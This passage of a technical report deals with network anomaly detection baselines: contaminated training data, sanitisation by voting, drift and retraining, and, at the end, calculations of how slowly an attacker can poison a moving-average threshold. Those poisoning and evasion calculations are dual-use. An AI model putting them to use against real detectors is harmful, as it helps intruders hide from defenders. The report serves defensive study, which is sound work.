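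Longer recordings are also more likely to contain an attack. If a brief attack has a 2% chance of occurring on any given day, a week's recording has a 13% chance of containing at least one, and a 30-day recording has a 45% chance. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues explain in *Casting out Demons* (2008) that more data makes a detector less likely to mistake a harmless item for an anomaly, but also makes malicious code more likely to get into the training set.

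### What to cover, and how finely to divide it

A sensor at the internet border misses traffic between internal machines, and so misses much of what an intruder with a stolen password does. CISA advises defenders to baseline installed tools, account behaviour and communication between systems. For administrators, the baseline should include which tools and commands they use, when they are active and which devices they connect to. Flow records can supply the times and devices, but the commands have to come from logs on the computers.

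The operator must then decide whether to keep one baseline for the whole network or separate ones for each group, service or device. Narrow baselines catch smaller departures from normal behaviour. Suppose a workstation uploads an average of 50 MB a day with a standard deviation of 20 MB, while the average across all machines, including the servers, is 200 MB with a standard deviation of 400 MB. If the workstation uploads 500 MB one day, that amount is 22.5 standard deviations above its own average but only 0.75 above the network's.

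However, each narrow baseline is built from less data, and a single machine can supply a larger share of it. The table assumes that 500 equally busy machines produce the million daily flows. The third column shows how long it takes to collect a million flows, which is enough to set a false positive rate of 0.01% to within about 10%.

| Baseline covers | Flows per day | Days needed to set the threshold | Share from one compromised machine |
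|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Group of 50 machines | 100,000 | 10 | 2% |
| Group of 10 machines | 20,000 | 50 | 10% |
| One machine | 2,000 | 500 | 100% |

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated what share of the traffic an attacker would have to supply before a detector of malicious web requests accepted each of 20 known exploits. The share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. These figures are only a rough guide for a first baseline, because they apply to a detector that began with clean data and kept updating. Still, they suggest that one compromised machine could be a serious problem in a group of ten but a much smaller one in a group of 50, unless it sends far more traffic than the others.

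A separate baseline for each service has the same weakness when few people use that service. If administrators open 40 remote-desktop sessions a day and an intruder adds four, the intruder supplies 9% of that baseline but almost none of the network's total traffic.

Groups of similar machines are probably the best starting point for a baseline. They provide enough data within a few weeks, and they let the operator compare each machine with its peers. A workstation that an intruder controlled from the first day looks normal against its own history but may look odd beside 49 others that do the same job. The comparison fails for a machine with no equivalent, such as a lone database server, or if the intruder controls most of the group. The operator should assign machines to groups by their documented role. If software groups them by their traffic, a compromised machine may end up in a group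 of its own, where its behaviour defines what is normal.

### Intruders who arrived before the recording

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state, shows how long an intruder can remain on a network. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a joint advisory from CISA, the FBI and other agencies, reports signs that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. If one of those victims had recorded a baseline during that period, the intruder would already have been inside.

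The exact start of such a campaign is also hard to date. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates Volt Typhoon's access to infrastructure in Guam and the mainland United States from mid-2021, but a foothold that was five years old in February 2024 must go back to early 2019. An operator therefore cannot count on an old recording to predate the intrusion.

Volt Typhoon's methods make its traffic hard to pick out of a recording. CISA reports that the group studied its victims' normal behaviour before breaking in, and that in some cases it may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours. Once inside, it mostly moved between machines over remote desktop with valid administrator accounts. It also "lived off the land", using tools already installed on the victim's computers instead of bringing its own malicious software. An administrator and an intruder who use the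 same tool from the same account can produce nearly identical flows.

CISA's red teams, which attack organisations to test their defences, often use these built-in tools, and CISA says that defenders rarely detect the activity. In many cases the organisation had no baseline to help its analysts recognise unusual activity. The guide therefore recommends establishing baselines and using automation, such as machine learning, to compare current activity with them. But the advisory on Volt Typhoon tells defenders to "assume significant dwell time", so a new baseline may already include the intruder's activity. In one confirmed case, the group extracted passwords at regular intervals, which a detector could easily learn as another scheduled job.

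The problem continued after the 2024 advisory. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks. According to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026), the group infiltrated hundreds of infrastructure networks through a rapidly rotating set of compromised devices. Because the devices keep changing, deleting traffic from known malicious addresses would probably remove only some of the group's traffic from a recording.

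Learned defences may encourage attackers to break in early. Hoffman's *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (2021) argues that attackers need to know how a learned detector works to deceive it reliably, and that they can seldom study a well-defended target's detector from outside. Breaking in well before the planned attack solves this problem, because the attacker can steal the training data or the model itself. An intruder can also poison the baseline of a detector that is already running. Hoffman thought competent defenders would watch for this, so attackers might prefer to tamper with the model while its supplier was still developing it.

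Hoffman calls the forecast speculative and presents it as a worst case. Volt Typhoon's long stays in networks fit the forecast's timing, but they are weak evidence that attackers would try to train a detector. The advisory says the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis and does not mention any such attempt.

An intruder also has to send traffic to contaminate the baseline. CISA found that Volt Typhoon did little except explore the network after obtaining valid accounts. A baseline recorded during that time might include occasional administrator logins from an unusual machine, but not a mass shutdown of equipment, which would still stand out. Contamination does more harm the more closely the later attack resembles what the intruder did during the recording.

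### Removing attacks by a vote

Nobody can check millions of flows by hand, so researchers have looked for automatic ways to clean a recording. This is called sanitisation. The method of Cretu and colleagues relies on the fact that most attacks are brief, so most stretches of a long recording will not contain any particular one. It has five steps:

1. Divide the recording into short slices of time. The researchers used 300 hours of traffic in slices of three hours, which gave 100 slices.
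2. Train a small, separate model of normal traffic on each slice.
3. Show every packet in the training data to all the small models, each of which votes to accept or reject it. The researchers used a further 100 hours of traffic for this step.
4. Discard the packets that too many of the models reject.
5. Train the final detector on the rest.

The score of a packet P is the weighted share of models that reject it:

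score(P) = Σ wᵢLᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here Lᵢ is 1 if model i rejects the packet and 0 if it accepts it, and wᵢ is the model's weight, either equal for all models or proportional to the number of packets it was trained on. The method discards the packet if its score exceeds a voting threshold V. With equal weights and V = 0.35, an attack that appears in 5 of the 100 slices scores about 0.95, because the other 95 models were trained on nothing like it. The method would keep it only if at least 65 models accepted it.

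The researchers tested the method on traffic from three university servers, using two detectors that examine the content of packets. Anagram records which short byte strings occur in normal traffic, while Payl models how often each byte value occurs. The recordings contained real attacks on forum software. Without sanitisation, Anagram learned these attacks as normal and detected none of them in the test traffic, but with sanitisation it detected all of them on all three servers. Payl's detection rates on the three servers rose from 0% to 77%, from 40% to 61% and from 64% to 87%.

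Sanitisation increased false alarms in five of the six combinations of detector and server. On one server, Anagram's false positive rate rose from 0.01% to 0.34%. The test traffic on that server contained about 656,000 packets, 70 of them attacks, so the detector trained on sanitised traffic would have raised about 2,200 false alarms, and only about 3% of its alarms would have been for attacks. The researchers also chose the value of V that gave the best detection, which an operator without labelled attacks cannot do.

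The 2009 extension by Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues sets both parameters automatically. It ends each slice when new byte strings have become rare. To choose V, it takes only the packets that at least one model rejects and calculates p(V), the share of them that the vote would keep. It then uses the V at which p(V) − V is largest. This gave V = 0.35 for one server, where Anagram detected 93% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.16%, and V = 0.02 for another, where it detected all attacks with a false positive rate of 0.10%.

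The method also needs a long recording. When Cretu and colleagues let only one of the 100 small models vote, the final detector flagged 99.31% of harmless packets on one server, compared with 0.09% when all 100 voted. A single model trained on three hours of traffic probably rejects so much ordinary traffic that little remains to train the final detector on.

Even with many models, the vote can remove legitimate activity that is infrequent. A backup that runs for an hour every night appears in only one of every eight three-hour slices. If it resembles nothing else on the network, seven eighths of the models will classify it as abnormal, and the final detector will raise an alarm every night. The operator could avoid this by letting only models from the same time of day vote on each slice. But a twelve-night recording then provides only 12 models for each time of day, and at V = 0.35 an attack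 that recurs on eight of those nights would stay in the training data. Month-end jobs would still need written exceptions.

Both studies are old, and both tested detectors that read packet contents, most of which are now encrypted. In principle, the vote works with any detector that accepts or rejects individual items, including flows, but these experiments do not show how well it would work with other types.

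### Attacks that the vote cannot remove

If an attack is present in every slice, every small model learns it as normal and none votes against it. To test this case, Cretu and colleagues inserted one of the forum attacks into all the slices and into the data for the final model. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38% on the three servers. Its false positive rate hardly changed, so an operator watching only false alarms would not have noticed the drop.

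An attack's presence in every slice is a problem only if the attack looks similar each time. In another test, the researchers put 20 samples of disguised malicious code into each slice, and every sample was different. All the models still rejected the 100 further samples in the data for the final model. An intruder who logs in the same way every day is therefore harder for this method to catch than one who constantly changes disguise.

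The researchers proposed that organisations share models of the traffic they have discarded. If an attack fills one organisation's recording but appears only briefly in another's, the second organisation's vote will remove it, and the first can then use the second's model of discarded traffic to find it. When one server's model had learned an attack and the other two had filtered it out, sharing raised average detection from 45–52% to 100%. Deleting every byte string that the models had in common also increased false alarms, because some of those strings appear in harmless packets too. Removing the matching packets and retraining avoided this, but took up to 33 minutes, compared with less than half a minute for deleting the strings.

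Sharing is less promising against an intruder like Volt Typhoon, which tailors its methods to each victim, because another organisation may never have seen the same traffic. Even if it has, administrators' remote-desktop sessions are normal there too, so it would have had no reason to vote to discard them.

Kloft and Laskov object more generally that an attacker who knows the small models can create data that all of them accept. Such data passes the vote and poisons the next small model, which then takes part in later votes. They did not test this against the voting method, but it follows from how the vote works, because the vote measures whether data looks familiar, not whether it came from an attacker. Their mathematical limits on poisoning do not solve the problem of a contaminated first baseline either, because they were derived for a detector that starts from purely harmless data. Cretu-Ciocarlie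 and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a legitimate change from a long-lasting attack that slowly affects most of the models.

### Checks that do not rely on the traffic

The operator therefore also needs evidence from outside the recording. The simplest source is an asset inventory, which lists each machine's role, software and owner. The operator can compare it with the recorded flows and ask a machine's owner to explain any connection that its role does not require. In one Volt Typhoon case that CISA describes, a server for a telephone contact centre was running a hidden program that relayed traffic to the attackers. A detector trained on that server's traffic could learn the connection as normal, but an operator with an accurate inventory could see that the server's role did not require it.

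A known-good configuration is a trusted record of how a machine should be set up. Comparing it with the machine's current state can expose added programs, scheduled tasks or changed settings, even if they have been there for years. The record has to come from the supplier or a clean installation, because a copy of the running machine may preserve the intruder's changes. CISA also recommends uninstalling software that a machine does not need and choosing a small set of permitted administrative tools. If the operator does this before recording, the baseline will include fewer tools whose normal use could mask an intruder's activity.

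These comparisons are less useful against an intruder who uses only a stolen password and the tools already on the machine, since neither would look out of place in an inventory. Finding such an intruder requires threat hunting, in which analysts search for signs of a break-in without waiting for an alarm. For Volt Typhoon, CISA suggests checking certain Windows application logs, which computers keep longer than security logs, for signs that someone copied the database of account passwords. Because the group deletes logs selectively, CISA also tells defenders to investigate every record of a cleared security log. Hunters should begin with the machines that could distort the baseline most, such as internet-facing servers, the servers that manage passwords, and any machine with its own baseline.

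CISA advises keeping a record of which systems the hunters have examined, and this record can also help the operator decide which systems' traffic to use for training. If the hunt finds an intruder, the advisory recommends assuming that every account on the network is compromised. The operator should then remove the intruder, replace the passwords and record the baseline again.

A hunt can miss an intruder, and CISA warns that no method of detecting these techniques is foolproof. The original flow records are therefore worth keeping after training. If investigators later discover that an intruder controlled a particular machine during the recording, engineers can remove that machine's traffic and retrain the baseline. At roughly 100 bytes per flow, five weeks of traffic on the million-flow network takes up only about 3.5 GB.

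## Updating the baseline as the network changes

Even a clean and complete baseline goes out of date as the network changes. Updating it limits the false alarms that drift causes, but takes analysts' time and can make the detector forget legitimate activity that it has not seen recently.

### What changes, and what a stale baseline costs

*CESNET-TimeSeries26* (Koumar, Hynek and colleagues, 2026) describes 995 days of traffic, from October 2023 to June 2026, on the network that connects universities, schools and other public institutions in the Czech Republic. It is one of the longest public records of such changes. Much of the change follows the calendar. The network carried about 16.7 terabytes on a typical teaching weekday and about a third less during the summer holidays. Other changes are permanent. A reorganisation of the shared Wi-Fi service in November 2023 raised the number of active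 addresses, and the number never fell back.

Traffic fell significantly in summer at 52% of the institutions but rose at 17%, so a correction fitted to the whole network would be wrong for many of them. Even one machine can greatly change a subnet's traffic. On a subnet with about 100 active addresses, a single address that appeared for three months in 2023 caused almost all of a tenfold rise in flows.

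Koumar and colleagues also compared the first year with the second. The distribution of daily flow counts had changed significantly for 83% of the addresses, subnets and institutions they could compare. The changes were large, which statistical significance alone doesn't show, because a year of data can make even a trivial change significant. The median Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.25. With a gap of that size, flow counts might stay below some level on 40% of days in one year and 65% in the other.

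To find out how quickly a model goes out of date, researchers trained a forecasting model on the first year of traffic data and ran it unchanged for the next 20 months. Its median error rose from 25.5% to 123.9% on a scale that ends at 200%, which means its forecasts went from being wrong by a factor of about 1.3 to a factor of about 4.3. The same kind of model, retrained every 30 days, kept its error near 29.5%. The researchers suggest retraining every two to three months. They did not measure false alarms, but a detector that compares traffic with such an outdated forecast would have to raise more alarms or tolerate much larger deviations.

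*Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports the number of false alarms at a company that runs part of China's power grid. Their detector learned the usual order of entries in each device's log, and an analyst checked its alarms. The table shows the false alarms on three devices when nobody updated the detector.

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
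| A | 14 | 25 | 79 |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 |

On device C, a system update around week 9 changed the order in which services started, and false alarms rose 45-fold. On device B the change was more gradual, as the number of users and their use of a file-transfer service shifted. The data came from logs rather than network flows, but both causes would alter network traffic too.

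A detector's threshold can become unsuitable even while the detector still ranks events well. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a malware classifier with a threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%. In two later months, the actual rates were 0.35% and 0.62%. Yet the classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one, never fell below 0.9986. Monthly retraining kept the false positive rate between 0.03% and 0.19% in all but one month. On the million-flow network, a rise from 0.1% to 0.62% would mean 6,200 false alarms a day instead of 1,000, so the operator should monitor the number of alarms as well as the AUC.

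### On a schedule, on signs of drift, or continuously

Updating on a schedule is the simplest policy. With monthly updates, a network change that happens at a random time comes an average of 15 days before the next update. If the change adds 900 false alarms a day, as in the earlier example of drift, analysts receive about 13,500 extra alarms before that update. More frequent updates shorten this delay but take up analysts' time even when the network hasn't changed.

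Updating only when there are signs of drift avoids some of that work. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) reports 400 experiments in which retraining on detected drift was much more accurate than never retraining and only slightly less accurate than retraining periodically. The experiments used malware classifiers, so the result may not carry over to network traffic, where the drift test itself can be a problem.

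Many drift tests compare the distribution of recent scores with that of older ones. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) lists the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test among those that researchers use to trigger retraining. With n flows in each sample, the test reports drift at the usual 5% level if the largest gap between the distributions exceeds about

1.36 × √(2/n).

With a million flows in each sample, that limit is 0.0019. Almost any two days on a real network differ by more than this, so the test would trigger an update every day. It can also miss an important change. If a new service produces 0.05% of the flows and the detector flags them all, analysts receive 500 extra false alarms a day, but the distribution of scores moves by at most 0.0005, which is below the limit.

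Counting alarms avoids both problems. If analysts usually see 100 false alarms a day, they will notice another 500. A rise in alarms can also mean an attack, and neither an alarm count nor a drift test can show who caused a change, so someone should read a sample of the alarms before retraining. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in attack detection as permanent and partly adversarial.

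Accuracy is a less useful trigger for retraining. The system in *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) checks its classifiers every day against events that analysts have labelled, and retrains them if accuracy, averaged over the classes, falls below 90%. With two classes, a detector that caught every attack but flagged 19% of harmless events would score 90.5% and avoid retraining. On the million-flow network, it would raise 190,000 false alarms a day. Operators can change the 90% limit, but a limit on the false positive rate would be more useful.

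Operators know about some changes in advance, such as a move to a new email provider. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026), which covers anomaly detection in general, recommends using such knowledge to schedule retraining, and suspending anomaly decisions after a detected change until the model has learned the new conditions. This pause is riskier on a network than in a factory process, because an intruder could exploit it. Operators could instead keep the old detector running and temporarily group the alarms that the planned change is likely to cause.

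The third policy is to update continuously. For a simple average, each new observation x moves the baseline μ a little:

μ_new = (1 − α) μ_old + αx

The constant α sets how quickly the baseline adapts. If the detector applies the update once a day with α = 0.05, the baseline covers half the distance to a new level in about 14 days and 90% of it in 45. For a neural network, the equivalent is to keep training the existing weights on each new batch. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) distinguishes this from retraining a model from scratch on a window of recent data. Continuous updating leaves little time to inspect the data and produces no clear series of versions for an operator to compare or restore.

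For most networks, the best policy is probably to count alarms daily, update the baseline after a confirmed change, and retrain at least every two or three months. That interval comes from the Czech network, so operators should adjust it after measuring how quickly false alarms increase on their own networks.

### The length of the training window

A detector trained on a short window of recent traffic adapts quickly. Fifteen days after a permanent change, half of the data in a 30-day window comes from the new network, compared with 4% in a one-year window. But a short window can miss rare events. If a detector is retrained each month on the last 30 days, a quarterly job will drop out of its training data long before the job runs again. The length of the window also affects how fast an attacker could shift the baseline.

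Continuous updates also reduce the influence of old traffic, but more gradually. With an update rate of α = 0.05 a day, last month's payroll run has about a fifth of the weight of today's traffic, and an event from 90 days ago has 1%. A lower rate would preserve both for longer, but the baseline would also take longer to adjust to permanent changes in the network.

A model needs at least a year of data to learn annual patterns. Koumar and colleagues tested forecasts for one university-like network, measuring their errors relative to those of a simple benchmark. A model trained on 40 weeks of data had a relative error of 1.37. Training on two years reduced the error to 0.87, but only when the model included a term for the annual cycle. Without it, the error was 1.39. At an office-like institution, a model with only a weekly pattern did just as well.

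They also used the other years' data to calculate an expected level for each part of the year. Christmas and the summer holidays then typically differed from that level by about 0.5 to 1.2 standardised units. A partial failure of the monitoring equipment still stood out at about 3.0, and the Wi-Fi reorganisation at 5.6. A detector trained on less than a year of data would raise an alarm every Christmas unless someone suppressed it.

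Operators can use a long traffic history to learn calendar patterns and a short one to estimate the current level. If traffic last Christmas was 40% of the November level, the detector can predict that this Christmas's traffic will be 40% of this November's, even if the network has doubled in size since. Storage is seldom an obstacle, since a full year of flow records from the million-flow network takes about 37 GB.

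### How a detector forgets rare activity

Neural networks can forget legitimate activity faster than a moving average does. One set of weights stores everything the network has learned, so training only on new traffic can overwrite what it learned from old traffic. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) traces this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, to a 1989 study and describes three kinds of remedy. Engineers can penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier data, mix stored old examples into each update, or add new parameters for new tasks.

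*Quantifying Catastrophic Forgetting in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (Banerjee, Bergqvist et al., 2026) compared methods for reducing forgetting in a detector for internet-connected devices. Replaying old examples gave the best overall performance. Synaptic Intelligence, which protects important weights, had almost no forgetting and trained efficiently. Replay is also easy for an operator to inspect because the stored examples are ordinary flow records.

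A replay store should hold a fixed number of flows per service and keep flows from confirmed rare jobs separately. Fu and colleagues point out that bursts of traffic update a model far more often than rare harmless activity does, so the rare activity gets lost. A purely random sample would not prevent this. If a quarterly job produces 200 flows among 90 million, a random store of 100,000 flows will probably contain none of them.

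Keeping every old example can also do harm. If an organisation has shut down its file server, a detector that still accepts traffic to the server's address could miss an attack that uses it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning with Strategic Selection and Forgetting for Network Intrusion Detection*, argue that outdated examples also slow adaptation. When a statistical test detects significant drift, their method discards old examples that no longer represent current traffic. It outperformed the methods they compared it with on two public datasets. But traffic that has not appeared this month may be obsolete or merely infrequent, and the operator's schedule of automated jobs can help to tell which.

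### Choosing what analysts should label

Analysts can label only a tiny part of the new traffic. If a new service produces 0.05% of flows, a random sample of 200 flows has only about a 10% chance of including any from that service. Sampling flows that score close to the threshold can also miss the service, because its flows may score far above the threshold.

OWAD, Han and colleagues' 2023 system, was an influential attempt to solve this problem. It updates anomaly detectors based on neural networks in four steps. The first step calibrates the detector's scores, because the raw scores may all lie between 0.90 and 0.99, which makes differences between them hard to interpret. OWAD replaces each score with its rank among known normal examples, so a calibrated score of 0.8 means an event looks more normal than 80% of those examples.

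In the second step, OWAD makes one histogram of the old calibrated scores, Q, and another of the new ones, P. It measures the difference between them as

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q).

To test whether chance could explain the difference between the old and new scores, OWAD pools them, splits them at random many times, and calculates the difference for each split. If fewer than 5% of the splits produce a difference as large as the observed one, OWAD concludes that normal behaviour has shifted.

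The third step selects examples for the analysts. OWAD tries to reproduce the new distribution with as many old examples as possible, since analysts have already checked those, and as few new ones as possible. It gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and searches for the weights that minimise

L_acc + λ₁L_lab + λ₂L_det.

L_acc measures how poorly the selected examples reproduce the new distribution, and L_lab measures the labelling work. L_det is meant to push each weight towards a clear yes or no. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ let the operator trade accuracy against effort. New examples that score outside the old range also go to the analysts, who remove any attacks.

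Finally, OWAD updates the model on the selected old examples and the new ones that the analysts have approved. It adds a penalty to the detector's usual training error L:

L + λ₃ Σ Ωᵢ(θᵢ* − θᵢ)²

θᵢ is the value of one of the model's parameters before the update, and θᵢ* is its value afterwards. The importance Ωᵢ is high if the parameter strongly affects the model's output for old examples that still represent normal behaviour. The penalty discourages changes to those parameters. Outdated examples have little influence on the penalty, so the model can forget them.

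In the power-grid trial, the researchers updated two detectors in week 9. By week 18, device C had 98 false alarms instead of 3,103, and device B had 154 instead of 1,678. On device A, the drift test found no shift, even though false alarms had risen from 14 to 79. The system selected about 200 log entries from that device, and an operator labelled and explained them in about half an hour.

The researchers also tested OWAD on network data recorded by decoy machines in and around Kyoto University between 2006 and 2015. Normal behaviour there changed as flows using UDP, a common transport protocol, rose from about 1% of the traffic in 2006–2010 to more than 85% in 2014–2015. In the first year tested, the updated detector had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for one retrained on old and new examples together. Han and colleagues judged that 5,000 labelled flows a year would be enough. Labelling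 that many is manageable, but decoy machines have few ordinary users, so an office network may need a different number.

Requiring an analyst to approve every new example also limits what an attacker can put into the training data. However, the power-grid trial counted only false alarms, so it doesn't show whether the updated detector missed more attacks. Han and colleagues left the problems of wrong labels and deliberate manipulation to future work.

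*Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) builds on this approach, applying a similar drift test and selection step to a detector trained on both normal and malicious traffic. Zhang and colleagues' method reuses old examples for the part of the traffic that hasn't changed, and analysts label new examples only for the part that has drifted. If there are more of these than the labelling budget covers, the model labels the rest, so an attack it misses can enter its training data as harmless.

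### IDSMorph: a separate boundary for each service

IDSMorph, Fu and colleagues' detector, updates its description of normal traffic without retraining its neural networks. Two encoders turn each flow into a list of numbers, so that similar flows get similar lists. One uses the sizes, timing and direction of packets, and the other adds information about which clients use which services. The researchers trained both encoders on one day of traffic from an internet backbone, and neither changes after deployment.

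On the local network, IDSMorph groups flows by service and looks for clusters of similar flows within each group. It treats the average of the largest cluster, C, as the centre of normal behaviour:

b = (1/|C|) Σ z, summed over the flows z in C

The system also calculates centres for related services on different servers, and for client behaviour within each service and across all services. It raises an alarm if a flow or its client is too far from any of the centres that apply. A new service has no centre until it has produced enough traffic, which limits detection at first.

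For each update, IDSMorph compares the new centre with past ones. If the series of centres is statistically stable, it uses them to estimate the current centre, so that a short burst of unusual traffic has little effect. If the series is not stable, it adopts the new centre unchanged. Keeping eight past centres gave the best results. With fewer, noise moved the boundaries too easily. Keeping more than eight preserved outdated patterns and increased false alarms.

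Fu and colleagues compared IDSMorph with 16 other detectors on 14 public datasets, training each detector on one dataset and testing it on the others. IDSMorph lost at most 0.12 F1 points on a 100-point scale, although the detailed results give a higher limit of 1 point. The other detectors lost an average of 55.43 points. In a test over successive periods, IDSMorph lost no more than about one point, while the others lost 33.13 overall, even though the researchers regularly fine-tuned them on recent data.

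The comparison between networks was not quite equal, because IDSMorph built its boundaries from unlabelled traffic on the new network, while the other systems ran unchanged. The results still support local adaptation, since IDSMorph scored 21.42 points lower without the updated boundaries. It scored 29.85 points lower with a single boundary in place of its separate ones, which suggests that a network-wide baseline hides many of the differences a detector needs.

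The researchers then ran the system for a month at a research organisation, where a red team attacked test systems using methods and times of its own choosing, without telling the defenders. The traffic comprised 2.27 billion records, and less than 0.0005% of it was malicious or anomalous. IDSMorph detected all the attacks, with a precision of 0.9999. If the percentage refers to records, at most about 11,000 were malicious, so this precision implies about one false alarm in the month. That rate is far below Axelsson's limit of one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events. When the researchers mixed in backbone traffic to make the network more changeable, IDSMorph's F1 score stayed above 99.04%, while the other detectors' scores fell below 5%.

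The result may depend heavily on tuning. In a separate test, raising the similarity limit for grouping flows from 0.9 to 0.95 lowered the F1 score from 99.94% to 96.01%, and a limit of 0.6 lowered the score to 73.36%. An operator without labelled attacks would find it hard to choose the best setting.

IDSMorph also assumes that attackers control fewer than half of the devices. Even if that is true of the whole network, it may not be true of a service that only three administrators use. The boundary for a service comes from its largest cluster of flows, so one busy machine could outweigh several quiet ones. Comparisons with other services and clients may expose that machine, but the researchers acknowledge that these comparisons fail if the attacker dominates those groups too.

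Fu and colleagues did not test IDSMorph against slow poisoning, and they list sustained poisoning as a remaining limitation. During the month-long trial, they excluded the red team's traffic when building the boundaries, so those attacks could not shift them. The update rule gives reason for concern, because a steady trend can make the series of centres unstable, and IDSMorph then adopts the newest centre without smoothing it.

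### Retraining as a defence against evasion

Updates can also make some evasion harder. An attacker who has studied a detector may find small changes to an attack that make the detector classify it as normal. If retraining then shifts the detector's decision boundary, those changes may no longer work.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested this with three classifiers on the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset. They retrained each classifier daily on a random sample of all the data seen so far, which also reduced forgetting. The simulated attacker had full knowledge of the first day's model and used its gradients, which show how a small change in each feature affects the model's error. The researchers altered the test data with three standard gradient methods, then tried the same altered data on the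 next two days' models. The table shows accuracy under one of them, projected gradient descent, which makes many small changes in succession.

| Classifier | Before the attack | First day's model | After one retraining | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.997 | 0.750 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| Convolutional network | 0.997 | 0.584 | 0.930 | 0.971 |
| Support vector machine | 0.998 | 0.150 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

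A simpler method of altering attacks, which makes a single change, reduced the neural network's accuracy from 0.997 to 0.756. Accuracy rose to 0.938 after one retraining and 0.966 after two, even though the retraining data contained no altered attacks.

Recovery was incomplete for the two neural networks. Under projected gradient descent, the first network's detection rate fell from 100% to 50.1%, and two retrainings raised it only to 86.1%, so about one in seven altered attacks still got through. The experiment covered only three days of one dataset. It did not include models retrained on unchanged data, so the new traffic may explain only part of the recovery.

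The benefit depends on the attacker having outdated knowledge of the model. Retraining does not hinder an intruder who can copy the model after every update, and elShehaby and Matrawy expect it to have little effect on random changes made without knowledge of the model. They also argue that real attackers can seldom carry out gradient-based evasion against network detectors, because they rarely know the model and their altered traffic must still work as an attack. Retraining therefore helps most against evasion that is already difficult, and each retraining gives an attacker on the network another chance to influence the baseline.

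## How accepted traffic moves the baseline: the mathematics of slow poisoning

A detector that leaves flagged traffic out of its updates can still learn from an attacker whose traffic it accepts. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly scoring, illustrates this form of baseline poisoning. For simple detectors, one can calculate how far the baseline can move and how long that takes.

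### Two alarm limits for one device

Suppose a device normally uploads 100 MB a day. The detector keeps a running average in which each day's accepted total has a weight of 0.05. An attacker who controls the device wants to upload 1,000 MB in one day without triggering an alarm, and prepares by raising each day's total to exactly the alarm limit.

If the limit is the average plus 30 MB, each day's total is 30 MB above the average, so the average rises by 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 MB a day. The detector will accept 1,000 MB once the average reaches 970 MB, which takes (970 − 100) / 1.5 = 580 days.

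If the limit is 1.3 times the average, it also starts at 130 MB. But each day's total is now 30% above the average, so the average rises by 1.5% a day, and this growth compounds. The limit reaches 1,000 MB when the average reaches 1,000 / 1.3 = 769 MB, which takes ln(7.69) / ln(1.015), or about 138 days.

| Day | Limit if it is the average plus 30 MB | Limit if it is 1.3 times the average |
|---|---|---|
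| 0 | 130 MB | 130 MB |
| 30 | 175 MB | 203 MB |
| 60 | 220 MB | 318 MB |
| 90 | 265 MB | 496 MB |
| 120 | 310 MB | 776 MB |
| 138 | 337 MB | 1,015 MB |

A margin proportional to the average is easier to move than a fixed one because it grows with the average, so each day of accepted traffic shifts the baseline more than the day before. The difference in time is greater for larger attacks. An upload of 10,000 MB would become acceptable after 18 years under the fixed margin but after 292 days under the proportional one. A limit of four standard deviations has a similar weakness if the detector recalculates the standard deviation from accepted traffic, since the attacker can raise the limit by making the daily totals more variable.

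Published detectors have used both kinds of limit. Siris and Papagalou (2004), in *Application of Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Detecting SYN Flooding Attacks*, counted requests to open a connection in ten-second intervals. Their simpler detector raised an alarm when the count was at least 1.5 times a moving average for four consecutive intervals. It caught every simulated flood that averaged 250% above the normal rate. But each new interval had a weight of 0.02 in that average, so traffic held just under the limit would raise the average by 1% per interval, and the limit would double about every 12 minutes.

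The detector in *Tracking Normalized Network Traffic Entropy to Detect DDoS Attacks in P4* (2021) tracks entropy, a measure of how evenly traffic is spread, and raises an alarm when entropy falls more than a fixed margin below its moving average. After an alarm, the detector freezes this limit so that the attack traffic does not bias it. Traffic that never raises an alarm can still move the limit.

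The upload calculation applies only to an attacker who needs to upload a very large amount in a single day. Under either rule, the extra traffic sent within the limit would add up to 900 MB in about three weeks, so someone who only wants to copy 900 MB of files would not need to wait for the baseline to move.

### Measuring the shift in radii

Most detectors use more than one feature, so the baseline can move in many directions. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) credits Nelson's 2005 work and a 2006 paper by Nelson and Joseph with the first analysis of this problem. Kloft and Laskov extended that analysis in 2012 to detectors that discard old data and to attackers who supply only part of the new data.

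Kloft and Laskov's detector keeps the mean c of its training data and flags a point x if ‖x − c‖ > r, where the radius r is fixed. It updates the mean with each new point it accepts and discards the points it flags. The attacker wants it to accept a particular attack A, which currently lies outside the radius. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the detector and its current state, and can add data but not alter or delete any.

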